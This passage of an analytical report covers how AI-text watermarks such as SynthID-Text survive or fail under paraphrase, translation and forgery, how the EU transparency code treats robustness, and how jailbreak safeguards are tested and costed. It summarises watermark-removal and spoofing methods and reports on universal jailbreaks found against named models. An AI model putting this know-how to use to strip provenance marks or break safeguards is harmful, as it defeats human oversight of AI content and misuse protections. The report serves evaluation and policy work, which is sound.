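| Marked passage makes up 25% of a longer text | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| Marked passage makes up 10% of a longer text | 3.9 | 85.7 |
| Lighter machine paraphrase | 65.4 | 97.6 |
| Heavier machine paraphrase | 49.8 | 87.7 |
| Translation into French and back | 23.2 | 92.1 |

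Unigram's figures look imprecise, since it apparently did better when the marked passage was a smaller part of the text. But its lead on swapped words and typing errors makes sense because the scheme ignores the preceding words. SynthID-Text's results for misspellings and typing errors differ by 60 points, so anyone claiming that the mark survives spelling mistakes would need to specify which kind and how many.

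Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, found SynthID-Text surprisingly resistant to synonym replacement. After they replaced 30% of the words, the detector still caught 98% of marked texts at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The link arithmetic suggests that so many scattered changes should do far more damage. The damage was probably smaller because a language model chose each replacement, and nothing in the procedure stopped it from choosing the original word again.

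A newer study, *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), tested SynthID-Text, Unigram and a cryptographic watermark on 100 prompts. The highest removal rate reported for SynthID-Text is 14%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the researchers counted a removal only if the text's score fell below 0.5, and unmarked texts averaged 0.501. Around half of unmarked texts score below 0.5, so even an attack that erased the mark completely would have counted as a success only about half the time. Their rule for Unigram was similarly strict.

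The average scores are more informative. Marked SynthID-Text output averaged 0.563, which is 0.062 above unmarked text. The table lists the reported removal rates next to the share of that excess left after each change, and does the same for Unigram's z.

| Change | SynthID-Text: removed | SynthID-Text: excess left | Unigram: removed | Unigram: excess left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (at most 30% of words) | 11% | 15% | 1% | 67% |
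| Deletions (at most 10% of words) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 74% |
| Swapped words | 9% | 18% | 4% | 87% |
| Translation and back | 2–3% | 40–47% | 4–5% | 73–78% |
| Paraphrase by BART | 3% | 69% | 2% | 53% |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 14% | 60% | 23% | 16% |

When synonyms replace 30% of the words, the link arithmetic predicts that 70% of Unigram's links and 17% (0.7⁵) of SynthID-Text's will survive, close to the measured 67% and 15%. But deletions removed much more of SynthID-Text's signal than the arithmetic predicts.

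Ng and colleagues name Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, as the most effective attack on SynthID-Text. On average it left more of the signal than translation did, but its results varied so much that more texts fell below 0.5. Replacing words with synonyms removed most of the signal but also damaged the writing, raising the number of grammatical errors per text from about 2 to 24. Liang and colleagues found the opposite order, with synonyms barely weakening the signal and translation weakening it greatly. Evidently, knowing which operation was used is little help in predicting its effect unless the tester also states how strongly it was applied.

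The cryptographic watermark embeds a digital signature in the words, and anyone can check it without a secret key. All nine changes removed it every time. Even ordinary handling can break it, as with the signed metadata on images.

Jovanović and colleagues ran the most demanding paraphrase test of SynthID-Text. They used an off-the-shelf paraphrasing program on texts of about 1,000 tokens, with no access to the key or the detector. An attempt succeeded only if the meaning survived and the detector, set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate, missed the text. More than 90% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2% and 26% for two older green-list schemes. But SynthID-Text was much harder to forge. A forger who had studied 30,000 marked responses succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with over 80% for the older schemes, although tripling the number of responses raised this to 15%. The two results are connected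 because a seed that depends on more of the preceding words gives a forger more patterns to learn but also lets each edit disrupt the mark on more words.

None of these four studies used human editors, so they don't show how well the mark survives when a person revises a draft by hand.

Like fine-tuning, paraphrase and translation can be accidents or attacks. A student might run an essay through a paraphrasing program to hide its origin, and a researcher writing in a second language might use the same program to make a paragraph read better. The edited texts could be identical, so no one could infer the motive from a low watermark score. A text watermark that fails under machine paraphrase therefore fails against both accidents and adversaries, at least for users who routinely polish their writing with AI.

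### Why no text watermark can stop every attacker

A better scheme might survive today's paraphrasing programs, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the key and the detector stay secret. The paper defines a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without clearly lowering the quality, whereas a weak one only has to resist a specified set of changes.

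The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text answers the original request as well as the marked text did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and that, when repeated, can lead from any good answer to any other in a reasonable time.

The proof imagines the attacker wandering through the set of good answers. At each step, the attacker proposes a random change and keeps it only if the text is still at least as good as the original. After enough steps, the current text depends hardly at all on the starting point. It also doesn't depend on the key, because neither the changes nor the quality check used it. But a watermark must rarely flag texts that have nothing to do with its key, or it would accuse human writers. If α is the false-alarm rate and δ measures how much influence the starting point still has, then

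chance that the final text is unmarked ≥ (1 − α)(1 − δ).

As the walk gets longer, δ shrinks towards zero, and the attacker's chance of success approaches 1 − α. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half this success rate, or 45% with a false alarm rate of 10%, because its second assumption covers only answers of at least median quality. If the walk needs t steps and a share ε of changes keeps the quality up, the attacker has to try roughly t/ε changes.

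An attacker doesn't always have to preserve the text's meaning. Someone cheating on an essay only needs another essay that would earn the same grade, so they can change far more than a paraphrase would. An attacker who needs to keep particular claims has fewer good answers to move between.

The second assumption is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from, and that a request with only one right answer can't carry a mark anyway. This shows that many good answers exist, but not that a series of small changes can quickly lead from one to another. If t were enormous, the theorem would still hold, but the attack would be too slow to matter.

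Their experiments show that some real watermarks can be removed in a manageable number of steps. They attacked three text watermarks on Llama-2-7B, using a weaker public model to propose changes. Average z-scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the 1.645 threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse on average, though that average covers only successful attacks. In all 40 trials, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text to the weaker model's own, so the weaker model couldn't have written comparable texts alone. The theorem also applies to images, and a version of the attack removed two image watermarks.

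The experiments predate SynthID-Text, but the theorem applies to it if the theorem's assumptions hold. Weak watermarks are still possible, and they can help developers keep AI text out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating less convenient. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to get easier as models get better at judging quality.

### Removal tools and the private detector

Within days of the announcement, developers released tools for removing Claude's mark. *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. The most popular tool, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, took about five hours to build and soon had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meyer supports labelling AI content but objects that this method marks a text the same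 way whether Claude wrote it or helped edit it.

The stars measure interest in the tool and are no evidence that it works. The tool doesn't guarantee that the mark is gone, and Anthropic had not yet released a detector that could check. The tool strips out hidden characters and metadata, but this can't affect a mark that consists only of word choices. It also rewrites the text, and the paraphrase experiments suggest that this will often remove the mark. Nobody without the detector could say how often this tool, or any other that claimed to remove the mark, succeeded.

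The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that someone who rewrites text to remove the watermark doesn't know which words carry it and so has to change many of them, which may make the text worse.

A public detector would remove the uncertainty, but like Google's image detector, it would also let attackers check their work. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that people could then keep rewording a text until the detector no longer found the watermark. Keeping the detector private prevents this, but attackers can still try to remove the watermark without confirming that they succeeded, since neither the paraphrasing program nor the attack in the impossibility proof needs a detector. Keeping it private also stops teachers and employers from checking texts, and most outsiders from measuring how often the detector is wrong. Anthropic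 plans to widen access over time.

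## The European code on marking AI content: two robustness duties in one rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must also make sure that people can detect the output as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2026), this grace period comes from the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act.

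Article 50(2) doesn't explain what a mark has to withstand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define robustness as the ability to tell a provider's AI content from other content under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks". The law therefore uses one word for both accidental and adversarial robustness.

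### The Code and its signatories

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts wrote it over three rounds of consultation, with drafts in December 2025 and March 2026. Its first section covers marking and detection by providers, and its second covers the visible labels that users of AI systems must put on deepfakes and some published text.

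Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs. In July the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate. The Commission says signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

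According to the European Commission's list, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, 103 of them for the section on marking. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but Article 50(2) applies to any generative system they offer in the EU.

For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, signatories must apply at least two layers of marking: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text, such as a chat reply, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and texts shorter than 200 tokens need none. One layer is also enough for a product whose output can't be exported, such as a car's navigation system. In other cases, a signatory may use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well as the Code requires.

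Some large companies were already working on both layers. Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that signing fitted Google's existing work on C2PA metadata and SynthID.

### Robust to accidents, assessed against attackers

Measure 3.3 of the Code, on robustness, opens with a general rule that marking and detection must together "maintain intended performance levels" under both common alterations and adversarial attacks, to the extent technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. Its detailed provisions treat alterations and attacks differently.

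For ordinary handling, signatories must ensure their solutions are robust to "typical processing operations". The table shows the three groups of operations the Code lists.

| Group | What changes | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| In-place modifications | The values of pixels or other samples, but not their positions | Noise, filtering, compression, screenshots, voice enhancement, word substitution, lookalike characters, new file formats |
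| Desynchronisation | The positions of samples, and possibly their values | Mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation, pitch shifting, time stretching, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation and back |
| The "analogue hole" | Content leaves digital form and returns to it | Printing and scanning, playing and re-recording audio, filming a screen |

Detection must also survive local changes, such as a face that someone has blurred for privacy.

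Signatories must ensure that their solutions are assessed for resistance to malicious behaviour "such as copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks". They choose which attacks to consider, but should pick plausible real-world threats for the type of content, the type of mark and the place where people will use it. The Code encourages but does not require them to limit how often people can query a detector and to update their threat assessment frequently.

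Suppose a company tests its image watermark and finds that regeneration removes it every time, as Cao and colleagues found with SynthID on 20 pictures. On a narrow reading of the Code, the company has met its duty once it has made and documented this assessment. The wording somewhat supports this reading. The Code sets out two parallel duties, one requiring robustness and the other requiring an assessment, and a lawyer would normally treat that difference as deliberate.

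On a broad reading, the opening rule also applies to attacks, and the later passage only explains how to test for them. A watermark that always fails would then be a compliance shortcoming, and signatories must act to correct any substantiated shortcoming. This reading fits the law better because the Code exists to help companies meet Article 50(2), which requires them to ensure robustness, and the Commission's definition of robustness includes resistance to attacks. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question definitively.

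Even on the broad reading, the duty covers only what is technically feasible. The Code sets no numerical pass mark, so companies largely decide their own "intended performance levels". An authority that objected to a removable watermark would probably have to show that a better one was available.

### Paraphrasing as ordinary processing

The stricter duty covers several operations that attackers use. The list of typical processing operations includes paraphrasing and repeated translation, which are also the main ways to remove a text watermark. It also includes homoglyphs, characters from different alphabets that look alike, although the Code's glossary notes that people may exploit them to confuse text marks.

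This is sensible in one respect, because people also paraphrase for innocent reasons. But taken literally, the duty requires more than text watermarks seem able to deliver, given how often paraphrasing defeated SynthID-Text in the test by Jovanović and colleagues. A company that uses a similar watermark can comply only because the law requires no more than is technically feasible.

The Code also doesn't specify how heavy the paraphrasing should be, saying only that typical operations cause varying degrees of distortion, depending on their settings. The same watermark could therefore pass one company's test with light rewording and fail a competitor's test with heavy rewording.

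A company would resolve much of the difficulty by testing the same operation in two ways. To test robustness to accidents, it could paraphrase each text once, with a commonly used program and settings, and count how often the mark disappears. To test robustness to attacks, it could let a tester choose the program and settings and try repeatedly. If a single paraphrase removed the mark 20% of the time and attempts were independent, ten attempts would remove it at least once 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 20% figure would apply to an ordinary writer, and the 89% figure to an attacker who could tell which attempt had worked.

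Attackers can tell this only if they have access to a detector. For plain text, signatories may restrict watermark detection to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. For other content that may reach the public, they must also give the public a way to check it. The European Commission (2026) goes further in its guidelines, preferring detection that can run on a person's own device.

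Local detection protects privacy and is safe for signed metadata, but it is much riskier for a watermark. Once the detector runs on someone else's computer, the company can't limit the number of queries, and an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. The guidelines let companies run their own detectors until a secure standard for local detection exists. No one has shown that such a standard would withstand attackers who have the detector.

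### A measure that fits forgery better than removal

Signatories must measure how well their solutions resist malicious attacks by whether those solutions can verify a mark's integrity. The Code explains this as checking whether someone has tampered with the mark or modified it to misrepresent the content's origin. This works well for forged metadata, because checking the signature reveals the forgery.

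No one can verify the integrity of a mark that has been removed. If an attack strips the marks from 950 of 1,000 AI pictures and the checker correctly verifies the other 50, every mark it examined was intact even though the attack succeeded on 95% of the pictures.

Another sentence in Measure 3.3 partly corrects this. Signatories must use the same performance metrics for attacks as for unaltered content, such as the error rate, and their samples must include their own marked content. Missed marks should therefore count as errors. However, the Code's glossary describes the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as "AI-generated or manipulated", which seems to cover only false alarms. A company that read the glossary literally could leave out successful removals. That would make little sense, since removal is on the list of attacks, but the Code would have been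 clearer if it had required both the false-alarm rate and the missed-mark rate.

Resistance to editing can also make forgery easier. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, found that no available method meets all the legal requirements for text. Marks that survive heavy editing are open to spoofing, in which someone takes a harmless marked answer and changes a few words to make it offensive, leaving the company's mark in place. Signed metadata would expose the change, but it is easy to remove. Combining such marks with signed metadata doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker can delete the metadata and then edit the text.

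A company can't easily abandon a watermark that forgers have learned to copy, because any new detector must still recognise content that the company marked earlier.

Some of the Code's protection against removal comes from rules of conduct. Signatories must forbid users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata, although for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. They also may not offer or promote tools made to circumvent marks. These rules may deter a business that could lose a contract, but they can't stop someone from using a free removal tool by a developer who hasn't signed the Code.

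### Strong and weak marks in one result

Signatories have to meet the quality requirements "holistically across all marking techniques employed rather than for each technique individually". This rule makes sense because, as the drafters concluded, no single technique can meet all four requirements in most cases. Testing each technique separately would therefore fail useful ones such as signed metadata, which a screenshot removes.

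However, a combined result can hide a weak mark. Suppose a detector reports AI content whenever it finds either a watermark or metadata. After ordinary sharing, the watermark survives in 99% of files and the metadata in 10%. At least 99% of files still carry a mark, so the company can report excellent robustness even though 90% of files have lost their metadata.

The same can happen with forgery. If the company reported only that its signatures exposed every attempt to tamper with metadata, readers would not learn whether someone could copy its watermark onto a photograph.

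Under the Code, detection results must show, as far as technically feasible, whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or something else. A fact-checker can then see that a picture carries only a watermark, but still needs a separate failure rate for watermarks to know how much to trust that watermark.

### Companies as their own examiners

Under Measure 4.2, signatories must test their solutions before they launch a system and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real-world use. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they use their own benchmarks and industry best practices. They can choose to bring in independent experts, especially for red teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system.

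Testing under representative conditions is the right way to estimate accidental failure but a poor way to predict how well a mark withstands attacks. A company that chooses its own threats and builds its own benchmark could test against a few known removal tools and report a low failure rate. The Code doesn't mention adaptive attacks, so the European Commission would have to rely on the phrase "plausible real-world threats" in Measure 3.3 to argue that companies must test against them.

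Companies that build products on someone else's model may rely on the model provider's tests. This spares small firms a lot of work, but an error in one test can then affect many products. National authorities can ask for a company's compliance documents and access to its marking and detection tools, so they could run their own attacks. Signatories don't have to publish their test results, which makes it hard for anyone else to compare them.

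### The case for flexibility

A stricter code could easily have been worse. If the drafters had listed specific removal attacks in June 2026, companies could have trained their watermarks against that list, and it would soon have become another fixed attack set. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, but new attacks appear faster than that. If the assumptions behind the impossibility proof in the previous section hold, companies also could not have met a duty to withstand every attacker for text.

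The law also considers cost, since marking may bring little benefit in some settings. The European Commission exempts certain technical output that stays inside a company, such as engineering designs. But it judges technical feasibility objectively, so a provider can't call a method infeasible just because it has few resources. Small providers can instead use marks from a model supplier or a specialist company.

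Cost is a weaker argument against watermarking itself. Puccetti found that marking text takes little computing power compared with generating it and doesn't significantly lower the text's quality. Serious attack testing is a separate expense that requires skilled people and has to be repeated as attacks improve.

The state-of-the-art condition gives attackers an advantage. According to the European Commission, "state of the art" refers to accepted good practice and doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. Providers therefore needn't adopt an unproven defence, which is reasonable, but an attacker can use an experimental method as soon as it is published. Providers must keep adapting their solutions as the state of the art develops, so defences should eventually catch up with each attack, although new attacks will keep appearing.

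*Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that advocates flexibility, supports mature solutions tested across many uses and deployed at scale. Wide deployment is good evidence of robustness to accidents, because users will have cropped and compressed files in many ways. It is much weaker evidence of robustness to attackers, who may have had little reason to remove the marks before and no reason to report their successes.

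These arguments don't make it necessary for companies to combine accidents and attacks in one result. The Code could have left the passing threshold open and still required companies to report a separate failure rate for each mark, along with the attacker's access and budget.

### How Article 15 separates the two

Article 15 of the same Act does separate the two duties, for high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The next requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act treats the first requirement as robustness and the second as cybersecurity, and a developer can't satisfy either with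 an assessment alone.

The wording of Article 15 would need changes before it could apply to marks. Someone who strips the watermark from a downloaded picture alters a file, not the AI system that made it. That person may also be the customer who generated the picture, and so hardly an unauthorised third party. But the division into two duties would carry over easily, with one for ordinary processing and another for deliberate removal and forgery.

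Article 15 does not apply yet. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* (2026) reported in May that the Omnibus agreement delays compliance for high-risk systems by 16 months. The main group of high-risk rules had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the delay would move them to December 2027.

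## How safeguard tests can keep the two claims apart

The European code lets a company combine accidents and attacks in one result. Reporting them separately requires two kinds of test, because random sampling can put an upper limit on the accidental failure rate but not on the adversarial one.

### What ten thousand clean trials prove

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 items at random from ordinary use, applies a random benign distortion to each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

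p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n,

which is 0.03% for n = 10,000. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than once in 20 tests, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%.

The bound holds only for the distribution the developer sampled, and only if the trials are independent. A developer might make 10,000 trials by varying each of 100 requests 100 times. If all variants of a request pass or fail together, the effective sample size is 100 and the bound is 3%. Heverin's study of reworded requests found strong clustering of this kind.

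A run of random trials without failures does not limit how often an attacker can succeed. The trials can easily miss a rare failing input, and an attacker who finds one can submit it every time. The adversarial failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Replacing the random trials with 10,000 failed attacks helps only a little. The bound then covers only further attacks from the same source, such as the same list or program, but a new attacker may use another source. The tester has to search for a successful attack, and readers need to know how hard the tester searched.

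### Five steps and a template

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, set out a procedure for such tests in February 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
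3. Gather evidence, such as attacks by a red team, automated attacks and tests on existing datasets. Outside parties should collect some of the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

A template accompanies the principles and turns them into concrete questions for developers to answer.

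The first step requires a developer to write down a threat model, which many of the claims in earlier sections lacked. The third step is looser because it accepts both fixed datasets and live attacks as evidence. A developer could therefore rely mostly on a fixed attack set unless the reviewers in the fifth step objected. The procedure also sets no pass mark. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published that May, addresses what to measure and what threshold to set.

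### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

To address this, the institute worked with outside researchers to write an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

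Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps a novice would need help with. The red team then tries to get answers, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

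Several rules keep the curves from making the safeguards look too strong. The developer pays testers for success and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the requests. The developer doesn't ban testers' accounts, because a banned tester would stop searching. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to obtain new accounts.

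The next stage turns hours into risk. If people make a attempts a year, each success does damage D, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer computes this once for a world without the assistant and once for the assistant with safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint, since its definitions include a separate curve for no assistant.)

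The red team's results come in through p(t). If a novice can use Q answers a day and needs time E(r) to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q).

In other words, the novice gets equally far but takes longer.

As an invented example, suppose ten people make an attempt each year, and nine give up after 60 days and one after 240. A novice can use two answers a day, so each request takes half a day without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards adds a day and a half, for a total of two days per request, so 60 days of work with safeguards achieves what 15 days would without them. If 15 days with the unprotected assistant gives a 2% chance of success, the figures might be as follows.

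| | Chance after 60 days | Chance after 240 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20% | 50% | 2.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 20% | 0.38 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk from 2.17 successes a year to 0.25, although each can be defeated. But if someone posts a universal jailbreak online, E(r) falls to almost zero and the added risk returns to 2.17.

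Clymer and colleagues therefore add three policies. The developer tests before release, keeps testing afterwards with a red team that also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and acts within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. They call the one-month limit arbitrary. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to use the answers. The argument would not work for harm that someone could do in a few days or with a few requests.

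The calculation rests on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in under two weeks.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.

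Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The number of attempts looks hardest to estimate conservatively, since an assistant that makes harm easier may also tempt more people to try. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its main benefit may be that critics can dispute particular numbers.

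The calculation also depends on the testers being more skilled than the attackers. That is plausible if the attackers are novices, but may not be true if they are a well-funded group of professionals.

### Hours and dollars

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish between them. The time its experts needed to find those jailbreaks is a much better way to tell the systems apart.

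| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One system, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight against well-defended closed systems | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about ten times as long |

A publicly known weakness worked on 98% of requests to the older of the two leading systems. The newer one required a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%. The fortyfold increase compares only two systems, with one attack on each, so it isn't a rate of progress for the industry. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the variation mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

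Hours of expert time measure only part of the effort behind an attack. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team used a custom program to send one system thousands of automated prompts, so a few hours of an expert's time can involve a lot of computing. The institute may also have more access than an outsider. OpenAI has given the institute's testers prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. An attacker without such help might need much longer.

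In 2026, testers still often found jailbreaks within hours. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These figures are for hacking, so comparing them with the seven hours for biology can't show a decline.

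In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As programs can do more of the search for jailbreaks, it makes more sense to measure the effort of finding one in money.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, finding one for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,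 and estimates that an attacker using the same approach would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can mislead, because an attacker needs only one and a hundred finds may be minor variants of each other. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak.

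A dollar figure can be compared with an attacker's wealth. Even $14,000 is less than half the $30,000 that the novice in the safety case might have, although the true cost for the two stronger models could be far higher.

A search that finds nothing gives a bound similar to 3/n. If every dollar has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak, a tester who spends S dollars without success can be 95% confident that the average cost of a find is at least S/3. This bound applies only to people who search the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, while the institute's experts had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI fixed those attacks before release, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks.

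### Two standards and what each leaves out

The draft AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system's answers to hazardous prompts in their plain form, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and grades the new answers by the same rules. The drop in score is called the "Resilience Gap". MLCommons reports that all 39 models tested scored lower under attack.

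Reporting both scores is better than reporting a single safety grade, but the gap between them can mislead on its own. A system that answers safely 95% of the time normally and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points. A system that scores 60% and 55% has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe in both conditions.

The baseline score is weak evidence of robustness to benign distortions, because plain hazardous prompts don't test typing errors, rewording or long conversations. The attacks are public, so the score under attack measures robustness only to a fixed set. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the wider AILuminate family has 59,624 test prompts. A sample that large narrows the margin of error, but only for prompts and attacks like those in the set. AILuminate also tests only single exchanges. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found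 that attack success rates in single exchanges and longer conversations differed by −35 to +55 percentage points, depending on the model.

The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It gives no scores. For generative AI, the attacker's goals are to disrupt the service, corrupt its output, extract private information, or get around restrictions to misuse it. Two testers who use these terms can at least tell whether they tested the same kind of attacker. The taxonomy covers only attacks, so developers need another way to describe accidents.

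### When the judge is wrong

Every attack success rate depends on a judgment about which attacks succeeded, and researchers mostly leave this to a judge model because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

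That result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so accuracy over all answers would surely be higher. But flagged answers are the ones that count as successful attacks, and people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) to be harmful. The share was this low even though they counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

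Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a safeguard never fails, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attack that tries 10,000 times on each target will almost certainly get at least one flag, so its reported success rate will be close to 100%. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, comes close to this. On one model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for false flags.

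Their correction is

corrected success rate = reported rate × share of flagged answers that are really harmful.

If an attack has a reported success rate of 80% but only 22% of its flagged answers are actually harmful, the corrected rate is about 18%. The study also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each target. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one in a set of ten is harmful. Using several judges helps less, because they often reach the same wrong verdict.

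The correction removes false successes but can't restore missed ones, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe. Misses can be common too. In the human check for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the automated evaluator missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 25%. It flagged none of the 100 harmless answers from Claude Opus 4.7, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%. The check included no harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7, so it couldn't measure misses for that model.

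Judge errors are easier to handle in a test of accidents than in a test of attacks. In a test of accidents, the developer can have people label a random sample of the results and adjust the failure rate accordingly. An attack that searches for high scores from a judge will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the safeguard's, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers may be far lower than its error rate on the answers the attack finds.

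### A form with two parts

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but a reader can't tell from them alone how many attempts each attacker had, or whether anyone adapted the attacks to Astra.

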